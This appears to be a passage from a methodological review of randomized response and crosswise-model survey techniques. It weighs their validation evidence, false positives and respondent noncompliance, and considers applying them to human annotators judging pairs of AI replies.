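Research since 2008 has concentrated on the crosswise model, in which people say only whether their answers to a sensitive and a harmless question are the same. In *A Meta-analysis of Studies on the Performance of the Crosswise Model*, Schnell and Thomas (2021) compared it with direct questioning on 141 items from 33 publications. The crosswise estimates were 4.88 percentage points higher on average (95% CI: 4.56 to 5.21). The gap was smaller in samples of the general population than among highly educated people such as students. It was also smaller in non-random samples, and most annotators are recruited non-randomly. Schnell and Thomas question how far the method improves estimates for the general public.

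The confidence interval is narrow, but it only describes the size of the gap, and careless answers can create a gap without anyone becoming more honest. People who tick "same" or "different" at random pull the corrected estimate towards 50%. If the true share is 5% and everyone answers a direct question honestly, about 11% of people ticking at random is enough to raise the crosswise estimate to 10%, creating a 5-point gap as large as the average one.

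In *Functionality of the Crosswise Model for Assessing Sensitive or Transgressive Behavior*, Sagoe and colleagues (2021) reviewed 45 studies and pooled comparisons between the crosswise model and direct questioning on 89 items. The average d was 0.49, well above the 0.28 for the older designs. The difference between the crosswise model and direct questioning was largest for items that very few people or nearly everyone admitted when asked directly, and it disappeared for items that about half of people admitted. Carelessness could also explain this pattern.

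Sagoe and colleagues conclude that the crosswise model helps most with sensitive behaviour. But they measured sensitivity by how far the direct-question estimate was from 50%, reasoning that people usually see rare behaviour as a departure from the norm. Random ticking would produce the same pattern, because it raises a 5% estimate a lot and leaves a 50% estimate unchanged. Of the 39 studies in the review that started from the assumption that higher estimates are better, 17 concluded that this is not always true.

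Searches found no newer meta-analysis, from 2024 to 2026, that compares randomized with direct questions. The nearest is a 2024 meta-analysis of doping in sport, which pools estimates of how many athletes dope but does not compare them with direct answers. According to *Charting the Scientific Landscape of Indirect Estimation Models in Doping Prevalence Research* (2026), it combined 33 studies of more than 43,000 athletes. Few of the studies measured whether athletes followed the instructions, and in those that did, an average of nearly 29% did not follow them.

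### Online experiments

Annotators work online, where the forced-response and unrelated-question designs have performed poorly. *Sensitive Questions in Online Surveys* (Höglinger, Jann and Diekmann, 2014), the most detailed test, surveyed 6,037 students at two Swiss universities about cheating and plagiarism. It randomly assigned them to direct questioning or one of five randomized designs, with about 1,000 students in each group.

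One forced-response design used a virtual wheel, which students could not check for tampering. Another asked the student to silently choose one of twelve numbered fields on the screen. A click then revealed an instruction in every field ("answer the question", "tick yes" or "tick no"), and the student followed the one in the chosen field. Since the student never clicked on that field, the software could not record which instruction applied. One of the two crosswise designs used the same method with a random "yes" or "no" in each field, and the other used birthdays and telephone numbers. The table gives the estimated percentage of students who had done each thing.

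| Behaviour | Direct | Forced response, wheel | Forced response, chosen field | Unrelated question | Crosswise, birthdays and phone numbers | Crosswise, chosen field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied in an exam | 17.9 | 22.8 | 18.8 | 17.2 | 30.1 | 24.7 |
| Used crib notes | 9.1 | 11.3 | 13.9 | 12.9 | 18.4 | 10.9 |
| Took drugs for an exam | 3.4 | −0.9 | −1.5 | 4.7 | 15.3 | 4.6 |
| Plagiarized part of a paper | 2.9 | 0.9 | 3.0 | 7.7 | 7.6 | 8.5 |
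| Handed in someone else's paper | 1.5 | 0.5 | −4.3 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 0.1 |

The forced-response and unrelated-question designs gave a significantly higher estimate than direct questioning in three of 15 comparisons and a significantly lower one in three others. All three lower estimates were negative, a sign that some students ignored the instructions. Höglinger and colleagues suspect that many students who had done nothing wrong refused to tick "yes" when told to.

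With the two designs combined, the crosswise model's estimates were significantly higher than those from direct questions for four of the five behaviours. Höglinger and colleagues calculated that between 3% and 30% of students, depending on the question, would have to answer at random to explain the gaps. They thought so much variation unlikely and favoured greater honesty as the explanation.

But the two crosswise designs gave different estimates of exam drug use, 15.3% and 4.6%, a difference almost three times its standard error. The designs rest on the same mathematics and the groups were assigned at random, so at least one estimate is probably far from the true value. Under the more-is-better assumption, we would choose 15.3% only because it is higher. Höglinger and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from comparisons like theirs without known true values.

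Randomization didn't make the students feel safer overall, either. About 81% of those who answered directly trusted the survey's privacy protections, compared with 69% to 77% in the randomized groups. The elaborate procedure may have made some students worry about a risk they hadn't thought of.

Earlier online studies were no more encouraging. Coutts and Jann, in *Sensitive Questions in Online Surveys*, tested several forms of forced response on computers. Höglinger and colleagues list that study as one of three in which randomized response did no better than direct questioning or did worse. They knew of only one online survey in which randomized response had clearly done better.

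### When the flattering answer goes up

Voting is a useful test of the more-is-better assumption because the flattering answer is "yes". Turnout is usually higher in surveys than in official records, so a method that makes people more honest should lower reported turnout. Holbrook and Krosnick (2010), in *Measuring Voter Turnout by Using the Randomized Response Technique*, tested the technique with American adults, and reported turnout rose every time.

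In one online survey, about 2,000 people tossed a coin. On tails they were to answer "no", and on heads they were to say whether they had voted in the November 2002 elections. Doubling the share of "yes" answers gave an impossible turnout estimate of 102%. In a separate group that was asked directly, 59.5% said they had voted. A telephone survey about the 2000 election used harmless questions instead of a fixed "no". Its turnout estimate was 111.6%, compared with 72.0% from direct questioning. Two more online studies gave estimates below 100% that were still higher than those from direct questioning, 81.3% against 66.1% and 87.1% against 69.9%.

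The instructions were probably not too hard for people, since the gap between the two methods in the coin-toss survey was larger among college graduates (51 points) than among people who had not finished high school (28 points). Holbrook and Krosnick suggest that randomized response may raise reports of everything, good or bad. If so, a higher rate of admitted theft or drug use doesn't show that people have become more honest, which would undermine most of the positive results above.

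A narrower explanation also fits the coin-toss survey, which is that people who had voted may not have wanted to answer "no" just because the coin landed on tails. The estimate would reach 102% if 59.5% of people really voted, about seven in ten of those voters ignored tails, and everyone else followed the instructions. Annotators who sincerely prefer the approved reply could likewise refuse to name the frank one, which would push the corrected estimate further towards the approved reply.

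There may also have been little lying to correct online. In a companion paper, *Social Desirability Bias in Voter Turnout Reports*, Holbrook and Krosnick found that the item count technique lowered reported turnout in telephone surveys but not in their internet surveys. That would make sense if some people lie about voting to an interviewer but see no need to when answering online.

### Applying the results to annotators

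Annotators have no interviewer to impress, so the 0.39 from face-to-face studies probably overstates how much randomization could help. The online studies are a closer match, and their results for forced response and unrelated questions are mostly null. Annotators may have more to fear than people who answer a web survey, because the requester controls their pay. But forced response did not reliably get more of the Swiss students to admit plagiarism, even though a student can lose a degree for it.

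Preference judgments are opinions, and only about 16% of the questions in the older meta-analysis dealt with ethical problems or attitudes. The strongest evidence for randomized response comes from people whose true answers were already known, for example from police files. Annotation has no direct equivalent, because no record can confirm which reply an annotator really prefers.

Annotators will split close to 50% on replies of similar quality, and Sagoe and colleagues found no gap between the crosswise model and direct questioning near that level. Randomized response could still help with such pairs. Few people would falsely deny something that half of their neighbours openly admit, but a 50% split between two replies may hide a true share of 60%. Random answering pulls estimates toward 50%, so it does little harm near that level and could not explain a rise in the frank reply's share from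 50% under direct questioning to 61% under randomized response. A shift of that size would be worth having, since it would raise the frank reply's lead in the Bradley–Terry model from 0 to about 0.45.

The more-is-better assumption causes more trouble, because annotators may disagree about which reply the requester wants. Suppose 500 of 1,000 annotators prefer the frank reply and 500 prefer the approved one. In the first group, 100 hide their preference because they think the company wants warmth, and in the second, 100 hide theirs because they think it wants bluntness. Direct questioning records an even split. If randomization made all 200 answer honestly, the estimate would still be an even split, and the experiment would appear to show that randomization had no effect.

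Researchers could avoid this by controlling what annotators believe. They could tell a random half that the company values warmth and the other half that it values candour, while asking both for their personal preference. If 40% of the first half and 60% of the second pick the frank reply under direct questioning, the 20-point gap shows how much the messages changed people's answers. Randomized response should shrink the gap if people were hiding their preferences, and researchers don't have to decide in advance which answer is honest. Carelessness would shrink it too, but only in proportion to the share of careless annotators. If 10% answered at random, the gap would fall from 20 points to 18. A gap that stayed near 20 points would suggest either that the annotators didn't trust the spinner or that the messages had changed what they sincerely preferred.

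## Studies that can separate honest answers from errors

Some of the extra admissions that randomized methods produce may be false positives, meaning that people admit to something that doesn't apply to them.

Suppose 300 of 1,000 annotators prefer the frank reply. Under direct questioning, 100 of the 300 hide their preference, so only 20% of all annotators pick the frank reply. The table compares this result with those of two hypothetical randomized methods, after removing the noise the spinner adds.

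| Method | Recorded as "frank" among the 300 who prefer the frank reply | Recorded as "frank" among the 700 who prefer the approved reply | Estimate | Judgments recorded correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct questioning | 200 | 0 | 20% | 900 |
| A method that makes people honest | 300 | 0 | 30% | 1,000 |
| A method that confuses people | 200 | 100 | 30% | 800 |

Under the more-is-better assumption, both randomized methods beat direct questioning by the same margin. Knowing that the true share is 30% would not reveal the problem either, because the confusing method produces exactly that figure by accident. The errors would show up on other pairs, such as one where nobody preferred the frank reply, because the same error rate would still give that reply 14% of the picks.

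Aggregate validation compares an estimate with the true share for a whole group, such as an official election result. Individual-level validation compares answers with the truth separately for people who have the trait and people who don't, so researchers can count false negatives in the first group and false positives in the second. If everyone in the sample has the trait, as in the six older validation studies, the comparison can reveal only false negatives.

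### Dice games on Mechanical Turk

The study most relevant to annotators took place on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where many of them find work. Höglinger and Jann (2018), in *More is not always better*, paid American workers $1 to fill in a survey on "Mood and Personality" and offered another $2 to anyone who won a dice game. Half the participants had already taken part in about 50 or more studies on the platform. Höglinger and Jann analysed 6,152 participants after removing people who failed an attention check or never rolled the die.

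Each participant played one of two games, chosen at random, with a digital die on the screen. In the prediction game, they silently guessed a number, rolled the die and reported whether they had guessed correctly. Nobody could check the guess, so participants could lie without being caught. But only about one guess in six should be right, so the researchers could estimate that about 25% of people had lied.

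In the roll-a-six game, participants won by rolling a six. The software recorded the roll. The instructions did not mention this, but participants could easily have suspected it. Only about 5% cheated.

The survey later asked whether they had reported their result honestly. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four question formats, after telling everyone that their answers would not affect their pay:

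- **Direct questioning** (769 people) put the question plainly.
- **The crosswise model** (2,313 people) paired it with a question about a parent's birthday.
- **The unrelated question** (1,540 people) used the first digit of an acquaintance's house number. If it was between 1 and 5, people answered the question about cheating, and otherwise a harmless one about their mother's birthday. House numbers start with low digits more often than high ones, so about 78% should have got the question about cheating.
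- **Forced response** (1,530 people) used twelve numbered fields with hidden instructions, as in the survey of Swiss students.

In the roll-a-six game, the researchers knew exactly who had cheated. In the prediction game they didn't, but they could still separate the two kinds of error. People who said they had guessed wrong were almost certainly honest, since they had given up $2. (In the other game, only one of 516 real winners failed to claim the money.) If any of these people appeared to confess to cheating, those were false positives. The researchers assumed that honest winners made the same mistake equally often, which let them calculate the share of cheaters who confessed:

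share of cheaters who confessed = (C × k − F / 6) / (C − 1/6)

Here C is the share of players who claimed a win, k is the share of those claimants who confessed, corrected for the randomization, and F is the false positive rate. The numerator is the share of players who cheated and confessed, and the denominator is the share who cheated.

In the prediction game, only 10% of cheaters confessed when asked directly. Forced response did no better. With the unrelated question, 15% confessed, but that difference could easily be chance. The crosswise model did clearly better, with almost 30% confessing, but it also classed 10.7% of honest players as cheaters. In a group of 250 cheaters and 750 honest players, it would produce about 70 true confessions and 80 false ones. It would classify about 740 of the 1,000 people correctly, compared with 775 under direct questioning, though that difference could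 also be chance.

Some of the true confessions may also have been accidents. The correction makes people who tick at random look like a group in which half cheated. So if random ticking caused the false positives, about 21% of honest players must have ticked at random. If cheaters did so equally often, random ticking would account for about 11 of the roughly 28 percentage points of confessions. The other 17 points are still more than the 10% under direct questioning, which suggests that the crosswise model did make some cheaters more honest, though the effect is much smaller than it first appears.

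Direct questioning did best in the roll-a-six game. About 70% of cheaters confessed, and the estimated cheating rate of 5% was accurate. Confession rates were lower under the randomized formats, in one case only 41%. The crosswise model again produced false positives, counting 11.9% of honest players as cheaters. In a group of 1,000 players, about 113 honest people would be misclassified, more than twice the number who had actually cheated.

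Höglinger and Jann also compared the overall estimates, as most earlier researchers would have. The crosswise model gave the highest estimate on four of five questions, including tax evasion and failing to vote, and was significantly above direct questioning on four. By the more-is-better standard, it was clearly the best method. It also came closest to the true cheating rate in the prediction game, so aggregate validation on that game alone would have supported the same conclusion.

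It is unclear why honest people made so many mistakes. Höglinger and Jann suspect confusion more than carelessness, because honest players did not make these mistakes when asked directly. They also mention an online survey on organ donation that found false positives too, using a different design and kind of sample. Forced response had the opposite problem, as it did with the Swiss students, and gave a negative estimate of cheating among honest players.

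### Deniability can protect lies too

Höglinger and Jann suggest a possible explanation for the lower confession rates in the roll-a-six game. A cheater who lied in answer to a direct question risked exposure, because the software might have recorded the roll. Under randomized response, nobody could tell whether a false "no" was a lie or the result of chance, so people who would have felt forced to confess could lie safely. They cite Lelkes and colleagues, who found that complete anonymity can also make people report less truthfully.

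The evidence for this effect is weak. Only about 20 of the people asked directly in this game had cheated, so the 70% is based on about 14 confessions. None of the differences from the randomized formats is statistically significant at the 5% level. Forced response came closest (p = 0.06).

If the effect is real, it would matter most for annotation tasks with a right answer. An annotator who suspects that the requester can check her work has a reason to take care, and a spinner would weaken that reason by giving her an excuse for every mistake. Preference judgments are more like the prediction game, because nobody can check which reply she really prefers. She already has little reason to be honest when asked directly, so a spinner would reduce her honesty less.

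### Blood donors and convicted offenders

Researchers can also detect careless answers without knowing anything about individuals by asking about something both admirable and rare. Honesty should lower the estimate, while ticking answers at random should raise it. In *Pouring water into wine*, Walzenbach and Hinz (2019) did this by asking residents of Konstanz, Germany, whether they had given blood in the past twelve months.

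Of the 485 people who answered a direct question, 11.1% said they had. Among the 855 who answered through the crosswise model, the estimate was 18.1%. Red Cross records put the true figure below about 4%, so many people gave flattering answers to the direct question, and the crosswise model made the error worse. Walzenbach and Hinz calculated that 17.8% of people must have answered at random if the direct answers were accurate, and about 30% if the Red Cross figure was accurate.

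They compared people by education, willingness to cooperate and need for approval, among other things, but found no subgroup in which the crosswise model clearly reduced the bias. The questionnaire's format may have mattered more. The crosswise estimate was 22% among online respondents and only 4% among those who used paper forms, while direct answers did not differ between the two groups. That looks bad for online annotation, but the paper group was small, and people who ask for a paper form may differ in other ways.

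A study with court records was no more encouraging. In *Asking Sensitive Questions*, Wolter and Preisendörfer (2013) interviewed 552 people in person whom courts had convicted of minor offences. Of those asked directly, 42.5% denied their conviction, according to *Survey on Asking Sensitive Questions* (2013), a set of slides by Höglinger, Jann and colleagues, including Wolter. Randomized response therefore had plenty of dishonesty to correct. But Hoffmann's dissertation on indirect questioning, *Indirekte Befragungstechniken zur Kontrolle sozialer Erwünschtheit in Umfragen* (2014), lists the study among those in which randomized response gave about the same estimate as direct questioning.

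Everyone in the sample had a conviction, so false positives were impossible. That makes the result more disappointing, because the design could have shown the benefit of randomization but not the harm from false positives.

### A referendum in Mississippi

The best result for randomized response comes from a question about politics. In November 2011, Mississippi voted on a state constitutional amendment declaring that life begins at conception. Most commentators expected it to pass, and in a poll the day before, only 44% of likely voters said they would oppose it. Almost 58% voted "no", so many opponents had apparently been unwilling to say so.

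Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro (2015), in *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, telephoned 2,655 people who had voted in that election, according to official records. They chose 19 counties where opposition was unusually strong given the vote there for the Republican candidate for governor. In those counties, 65.3% of votes were "no", but only about 30% of people asked directly said they had voted "no", or 40% of those who gave a clear yes or no.

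For the randomized version, 943 people tossed a coin. Those who got heads were told to say "yes", and those who got tails were told to say whether they had voted "yes". Of those who answered, 68.5% said "yes". Heads should account for 50 points of that, leaving 18.5 points from the half who got tails, so the estimated "yes" vote is 18.5 out of 50, or 37%. The estimated "no" vote is therefore 63%, within about 2 points of the truth. Weighted estimates for each county were off by an average of 4 points, compared with 24 under direct questioning and 15 under the item count technique.

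This validates only the aggregate estimate, because a secret ballot hides how each person voted. Errors could therefore have brought the estimate closer to the actual result. Before the real question, people practised the procedure on a question about whether they had voted at all. Official records showed that they all had, so everyone should have said "yes" whichever way the coin landed. About 8% said "no". If the same share automatically said "no" to the real question, the estimate for everyone else would fall from 63% to about 51%.

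Rosenfeld and colleagues checked for this problem by comparing counties. If automatic "no" answers had inflated the estimates, counties with more of them in the practice round should also have had higher estimates of the "no" vote, but they didn't. When the researchers asked how the practice toss had landed, 65% of those who answered said heads, rather than the roughly 50% expected. After allowing for people who said "heads" without tossing the coin, they recalculated the "no" vote as 54.9%.

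Even 51% or 55% is well above the 40% from direct questioning, so randomization probably made voters more honest, though the near-perfect match may be partly luck. The result also matters for annotation because a vote, like a preference judgment, is a choice between two options that can reveal someone's values. But unlike most annotators, these voters were talking to an interviewer.

### Anagrams that nobody could solve

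In *A strong validation of the Crosswise Model using experimentally induced cheating behavior*, Hoffmann and colleagues (2015) gave 664 members of a German university's online research panel three scrambled words and asked how many they had solved. In a pretest with 136 people, everyone had solved two of the words and nobody had solved the third. Participants could enter a lottery for gift certificates worth up to €100 only if they said they had solved all three. The 103 who said this, 15.5% of the sample, were almost certainly lying.

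The researchers then asked people whether they had exaggerated their score. When asked directly, 5.1% admitted it. The crosswise estimate was 13.0%, which was significantly higher and not significantly different from the true figure. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the crosswise model can control for social desirability bias.

The researchers knew who had cheated but compared only the totals, and false positives could produce the same total. If the crosswise model had classed 11% of honest people as cheaters, as it did on Mechanical Turk, those false positives would account for 9.3 of the 13 percentage points in its estimate. The remaining 3.7 points would mean only about 24% of cheaters had confessed, fewer than the roughly 33% who confessed when asked directly. If there were no false positives, about 84% of cheaters confessed. The published totals fit either account, but analyzing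 cheaters and honest participants separately could help decide between them.

Hoffmann also describes a 2014 study by Moshagen and colleagues, who asked people to roll a die in secret and paid them for reporting certain numbers. About half of those who claimed the money had cheated. A direct question badly underestimated the cheating, while a variant of randomized response came fairly close. Since the rolls were secret, this study too relied on totals. In *Can detailed instructions and comprehension checks increase the validity of crosswise model estimates?*, Meisters, Hoffmann and Musch (2020) acknowledge that the crosswise model may sometimes produce false positives.

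### Why the results differ

| Study | True share | Direct questioning | Randomized estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Höglinger and Jann, prediction game | about 25% | under 5% | under 5% to about 15% |
| Höglinger and Jann, roll-a-six game | 5% | about 5% | just below 0% to about 13% |
| Walzenbach and Hinz | under 4% | 11% | 18% |
| Wolter and Preisendörfer | 100% | 57.5% | about the same as direct |
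| Rosenfeld and colleagues | 65% | 40% | 63% |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 15.5% | 5% | 13% |

Randomized response can't help if people are already honest, which is why it didn't help in the roll-a-six game overall. But a question's sensitivity only partly explains when the method helps. Direct questioning was off by more than 20 points in both the prediction game and the Mississippi survey, and a randomized method closed most of that gap only in Mississippi.

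Better instructions may have helped there. The voters had an interviewer to guide them and a practice question, while the Mechanical Turk workers had only text on a screen. Rosenfeld and colleagues think Holbrook and Krosnick's telephone survey failed partly because participants had no practice and partly because they had to keep two questions in mind, while the Mississippi voters had only one. But an interviewer is evidently not enough, since Wolter and Preisendörfer's participants had one too.

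The samples also differ. Experienced Mechanical Turk workers may rush through instructions that voters on the phone or volunteers on a university panel would take seriously. No study gave the same procedure to both groups, so the size of this effect is unknown. Annotators paid by the task are probably more like the Mechanical Turk workers.

False positives do the most harm when the sensitive answer is rare. A false positive rate of 11% adds about 10 points to the estimate if 5% of people have the trait, but only about 4 points if 65% do. In the prediction game, the crosswise model raised the share of cheaters who confessed by about 18 points and wrongly classed about 11% of honest players as cheaters. At those rates, it would classify more people correctly than direct questioning only if more than about 37% of the group had the trait.

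That is more encouraging for preference judgments, which often split fairly evenly, than for surveys of crime. If 50% prefer the frank reply and the same rates apply, the crosswise model would get about 4 more judgments right in every 100, before accounting for the added noise. But admitting to cheating for $2 is very different from admitting to preferring a blunt reply, so the rates could easily differ.

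The favourable studies all relied on totals. Of the experiments here, only the dice games counted both kinds of error, and no randomized method improved overall accuracy in them. The Mississippi and anagram results weren't necessarily accidents, but a requester deciding whether to randomize online judgments should give the dice games more weight, especially as their participants were crowd workers.

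### What could count as the truth about a preference

Researchers can't look up an annotator's real preference, but they could create several partial substitutes, each measuring something slightly different.

One study could use pairs of replies in which one reply contains a factual mistake. Researchers could first pay annotators a bonus for finding the mistake, to learn who notices it. Later, they could ask the same annotators which reply is more accurate, under guidelines that seem to favour the flawed reply because it is warmer. An annotator who found the mistake but calls the flawed reply more accurate is probably giving the answer she thinks the requester wants. The question has to be about accuracy because she might sincerely prefer the warmer reply despite its mistake.

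Half of the pairs should have the mistake in the frank reply instead. An annotator who found it has no reason to call that reply more accurate, so any such answers in the corrected estimate are false positives. With both kinds of pair, researchers could measure false positives and false negatives separately, as Höglinger and Jann did. They would learn how annotators handle pressure on factual judgments, but people may be more or less willing to hide their views on taste or politics.

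Studies could measure taste more closely by giving annotators real choices. Annotators could ask for something they need, such as comments on their own job application, see the opening lines of two replies, and choose one to receive in full. If a separate organization ran this stage and kept the choices from the requester, annotators would have good reason to pick the reply they wanted. With their consent, researchers could later compare these choices with the judgments the same people gave the requester. A mismatch would not always mean the annotator lied, because someone may want encouragement for themselves and still think blunt criticism is the better reply.

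An anonymous ballot would be the nearest equivalent to the Mississippi referendum. Annotators would vote on a set of pairs without giving a name or account number, and researchers would compare the totals with the estimates from direct and randomized questions. This would work for opinions as well as facts, but its accuracy would depend on annotators trusting that the ballot was anonymous. If an estimate matched the ballot total, researchers still could not tell whether annotators had answered honestly or their errors had cancelled out.

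Researchers could also assign preferences, telling each annotator which reply to treat as their favourite and having them report it with the spinner or the crosswise model. The annotators would have nothing to hide, so any errors beyond those expected by chance would come from the procedure. This would be a cheap way to find out how many false positives a design produces before using it on real judgments, though it would not test honesty.

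## Whether people understand, trust and follow the procedure

After one telephone survey and eight internet surveys on voting, Holbrook and Krosnick concluded that participants had been either unable or unwilling to carry out randomized response. Clearer instructions can help only those who are unable. For the method to work, people must understand the instructions, believe that the procedure protects them, and follow the instructions even when the required answer makes them look bad. An annotator might understand how to use a spinner but still pick the approved answer every time because she suspects that the requester has another way of learning what she thinks.

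### Understanding the instructions

Hoffmann, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2017) tested four indirect techniques in *On the comprehensibility and perceived privacy protection of indirect questioning techniques* and found all of them harder to understand than a direct question. People with less education had more difficulty. *Substance or Noise?* (Meisters, Hoffmann and Musch, 2023) reports that the crosswise model was the easiest of the four, and that about 10% of answers to the direct question were also wrong. Some mistakes therefore come from inattention, which simpler instructions wouldn't prevent.

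De Schrijver looked at understanding more closely in a web survey about unethical behaviour at work. She recruited 272 people through friends, family and Facebook, most of them highly educated. Of these, 123 used the two-dice version of forced response, and 149 rolled dice to determine whether they answered the sensitive question or a harmless one. Both groups then rated statements about the procedure from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree).

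People understood forced response better than the unrelated-question method, although De Schrijver had expected it to be harder because it sometimes tells people to give a false answer. Their average rating for "It was clear when I had to answer what" was 5.33, against 4.54 in the unrelated-question group. She suspects the layout confused the unrelated-question group, because it showed two questions but only one place to answer, below the second. Annotation software could easily cause the same confusion by showing a spinner, two replies and a single pair of buttons.

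People in the forced-response group were less sure that the procedure guaranteed secrecy (4.54) than they were about what to answer. Across both groups, 57 people, about one in five, quit during the randomized questions. De Schrijver's study had no direct-question group, so we can't tell how many would have quit if asked directly.

### Believing in the protection

The ratings suggest mild confidence in both groups, although De Schrijver describes trust as low. Both groups averaged about 4.8 out of 6 for confidence that their answers were secret. For "I do not trust this questioning method", the averages were 3.19 and 3.06, where 3 means "somewhat disagree". Participants were more doubtful that the survey was serious, and on average somewhat agreed that it seemed more like a game than real research.

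Two earlier studies that De Schrijver summarizes found a wider gap between understanding and trust. In a web survey by Coutts and Jann, most people understood forced response, but only a minority trusted its guarantee of anonymity. Most of the people Lensvelt-Mulders and Boeije interviewed found the instructions clear but did not believe the device could protect their privacy.

Some of that distrust may apply to surveys in general, so it helps to compare randomized questions with direct ones. The Swiss students who answered directly trusted the privacy protections slightly more than those who answered randomized questions. Meisters and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked 2,317 German mothers whether they had smoked during a pregnancy. On a seven-point scale that included confidence in privacy, mothers who answered directly rated their question format at 5.93, and those who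 used a version of the crosswise model rated theirs at 5.78. The difference is small, but the crosswise model did not make people feel safer, as it is meant to.

Quatember (2018), in *A discussion of the two different aspects of privacy protection*, distinguishes the protection a procedure actually offers from the protection people perceive. Actual protection makes the estimate less precise, while perceived protection determines whether people cooperate. A requester who lowers the keep probability from 0.75 to 0.65 therefore certainly loses precision, but gets more honest answers only if annotators notice the added protection and care about it. A better explanation of the procedure could make them feel safer without reducing precision.

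The same problem arises with differential privacy, whose guarantees rest on proofs that few people can check. Bullek, Garboski and colleagues (2017) examined when people trust randomized response, a form of differential privacy, in *Towards Understanding Differential Privacy*. Telling annotators that ε is 1.10 is unlikely to reassure many of them. A requester could instead say that, of every 100 people recorded as choosing the frank reply, about 44 really preferred the other one. That figure assumes Warner's design with p = 0.75 and 30% of people preferring the frank reply, so it would change from pair to pair.

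### When innocent people refuse to say "yes"

People who understand and trust the device may still disobey it, because obeying can make an innocent person look guilty. Suppose everyone in a group uses the two-dice version of forced response, and a researcher knows that 10% of them have shoplifted. If the dice require a woman who has never stolen anything to say "yes" and she does, the researcher's estimate of the chance that she is a shoplifter rises from 10% to 38%. If she ignores the dice and says "no", it falls to about 1%. If she had been asked directly, she could have said "no" honestly.

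In *When and why randomized response techniques (fail to) elicit the truth*, John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2018) studied this fear in nine experiments. In most of them, randomized response gave lower estimates than direct questioning. In four, its estimates were also less accurate, and several of the later experiments produced impossible negative estimates. In one experiment, they traced the problem to people's concern that others would misread an innocent answer as an admission.

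Very little disobedience can produce such results. In the shoplifting example, the dice roll requires 15% of the group to say "yes" although they have never stolen anything. If half of them refuse, the estimate falls from 10% to zero, even if every shoplifter follows the instructions. If more than half refuse, it becomes negative.

Edgell measured disobedience by secretly fixing what the device would show, so he knew what each person should say. *Modeling Evasive Response Bias in Randomized Response* (Sayed, Cruyff and van der Heijden, 2024) reports that 25% of people said "no" when the device required a "yes". If a quarter of the innocent people in the shoplifting example did the same, the estimate would be 5%, half the true figure. Some people Boeije and Lensvelt-Mulders interviewed in 2002 admitted changing their answers because they did not want to incriminate themselves falsely.

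John and colleagues also found that the problem disappeared when the behaviour was socially desirable, even if the researchers had merely described it that way. A simple change to the procedure, designed to make people worry less about misinterpretation, reduced the problem but did not remove it, and helped most when that worry was strong.

An annotator who prefers the approved reply is in the same position as the innocent shopper. If 30% of annotators prefer the frank reply and the two dice force her to choose it, the requester's estimate of the chance that she prefers it rises from 30% to 70%. It would be better to reassure her by saying that both choices are welcome than by describing frank replies as desirable, which would tell annotators what the company wants and make the approved reply the risky choice. The requester could also label each button "I prefer this reply, or the dice told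 me to choose it", so that nobody has to make a false statement.

### Finding people who always give the safe answer

Self-protective answering means giving the safe answer whatever the randomizing device shows. An ordinary randomized survey cannot detect it, because it produces only one number, the share of people who say "yes", and researchers need that number to estimate how many people have the sensitive trait. They would need a second number to also estimate how many people answer self-protectively.

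Clark and Desharnais obtained one by dividing the sample into two groups with different randomization probabilities, a method known as cheater detection. Sayed and colleagues illustrate the idea with two statements, "I used doping" and "I never used doping". In the first group, the device selects the first statement with a probability of 80% and the second with a probability of 20%. In the second group, the probabilities are reversed. If everyone follows the instructions, the shares answering "no" in the two groups add up to 100%. People who always say "no" raise the share in both groups, so any excess over 100% is the estimated share of cheaters, c:

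c = (share saying "no" in group 1) + (share saying "no" in group 2) − 1

Suppose 70% say "no" in the first group and 40% in the second. The total is 110%, so about 10% are cheaters. Solving the remaining equations gives 20% obedient dopers and 70% obedient non-dopers. Since the cheaters' true answers are unknown, the share who dope could be anywhere from 20% to 30%. The calculation assumes that the two groups contain equal shares of cheaters, that everyone else answers truthfully, and that "no" is the safe answer for everybody.

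Böckenholt and van der Heijden instead ask several sensitive questions and look for an unexpectedly large number of people who answer "no" to all of them. This requires an assumption about how the true answers are related, for example that using one drug is independent of using another. A common version also assumes that self-protective people are as likely as everyone else to have the trait. In the example above, that assumption would put the share who dope at 22%. The true share would be higher if people who dope are more likely to protect themselves.

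Sayed and colleagues propose asking two questions, whether a person has ever doped and whether they doped in the last year, and randomizing each answer. Anyone who doped in the last year has also doped at some time, so only three combinations of true answers are possible, but the randomized answers can form four. The extra combination provides the second number without splitting the sample. A requester could do the same by asking whether the frank reply is better and whether it is much better, since anyone who thinks it is much better must also think it is better.

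All these methods need a safe answer that everybody recognizes, and preference pairs may not have one. Suppose half of the annotators have a keep probability of 0.8 and the other half 0.2. In each group, 10% always choose the approved reply because they think the company wants warmth, and another 10% always choose the frank reply because they think it wants bluntness. The two "approved" shares would still add up to 100%, just as they would if everyone followed the spinner, so the test would not detect the 20% who ignored it. A requester could partly avoid this by first asking annotators which reply they think the company favours, then running the test separately for each belief.

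### Random answering and the 2026 correction

Walzenbach and Hinz note that the crosswise model offers no self-protective strategy, but people may still think that one answer is safer. Sayed, Cruyff and colleagues (2026), in *The Extended Crosswise Model Adjusted for Random Answering*, analysed four surveys of elite athletes in which some respondents apparently always chose "different".

The athlete surveys used the extended crosswise model, which splits the sample in the same way as cheater detection. Each athlete memorized one of five random numbers, then saw a second list that repeated either one or four of them. The harmless question was whether the memorized number appeared again, so the chance of a true "yes" was one in five for one group and four in five for the other. If everyone followed the instructions, the shares saying their two answers were "different" would add up to 100% across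 the groups. In the first survey, 36% of one group and 75% of the other chose "different". These shares add up to 110.6% before rounding, so about 10.6% of athletes seem to have chosen "different" automatically.

People who answer at random are invisible to this test. They choose "different" about half the time in each group, which contributes exactly what the test expects from people who follow the instructions. But they still pull the estimate towards 50%. If π is the true share and γ is the share answering at random, the average error is:

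bias = γ × (0.5 − π)

Suppose the true share is 10%. If 20% of people answer at random, the estimate rises to 18%.

To measure γ, some researchers asked people whether they had answered at random, and between 2% and 19% said they had. But someone who ticks boxes at random may answer that question at random too. Atsusaka and Stevenson proposed adding a crosswise question about something that applies to nobody, such as having paid a bribe to move up the waiting list for an organ transplant. If the estimated share of people it applies to is above zero, some people are probably answering at random. Researchers still can't tell which ones, because the harmless question hides each person's answer.

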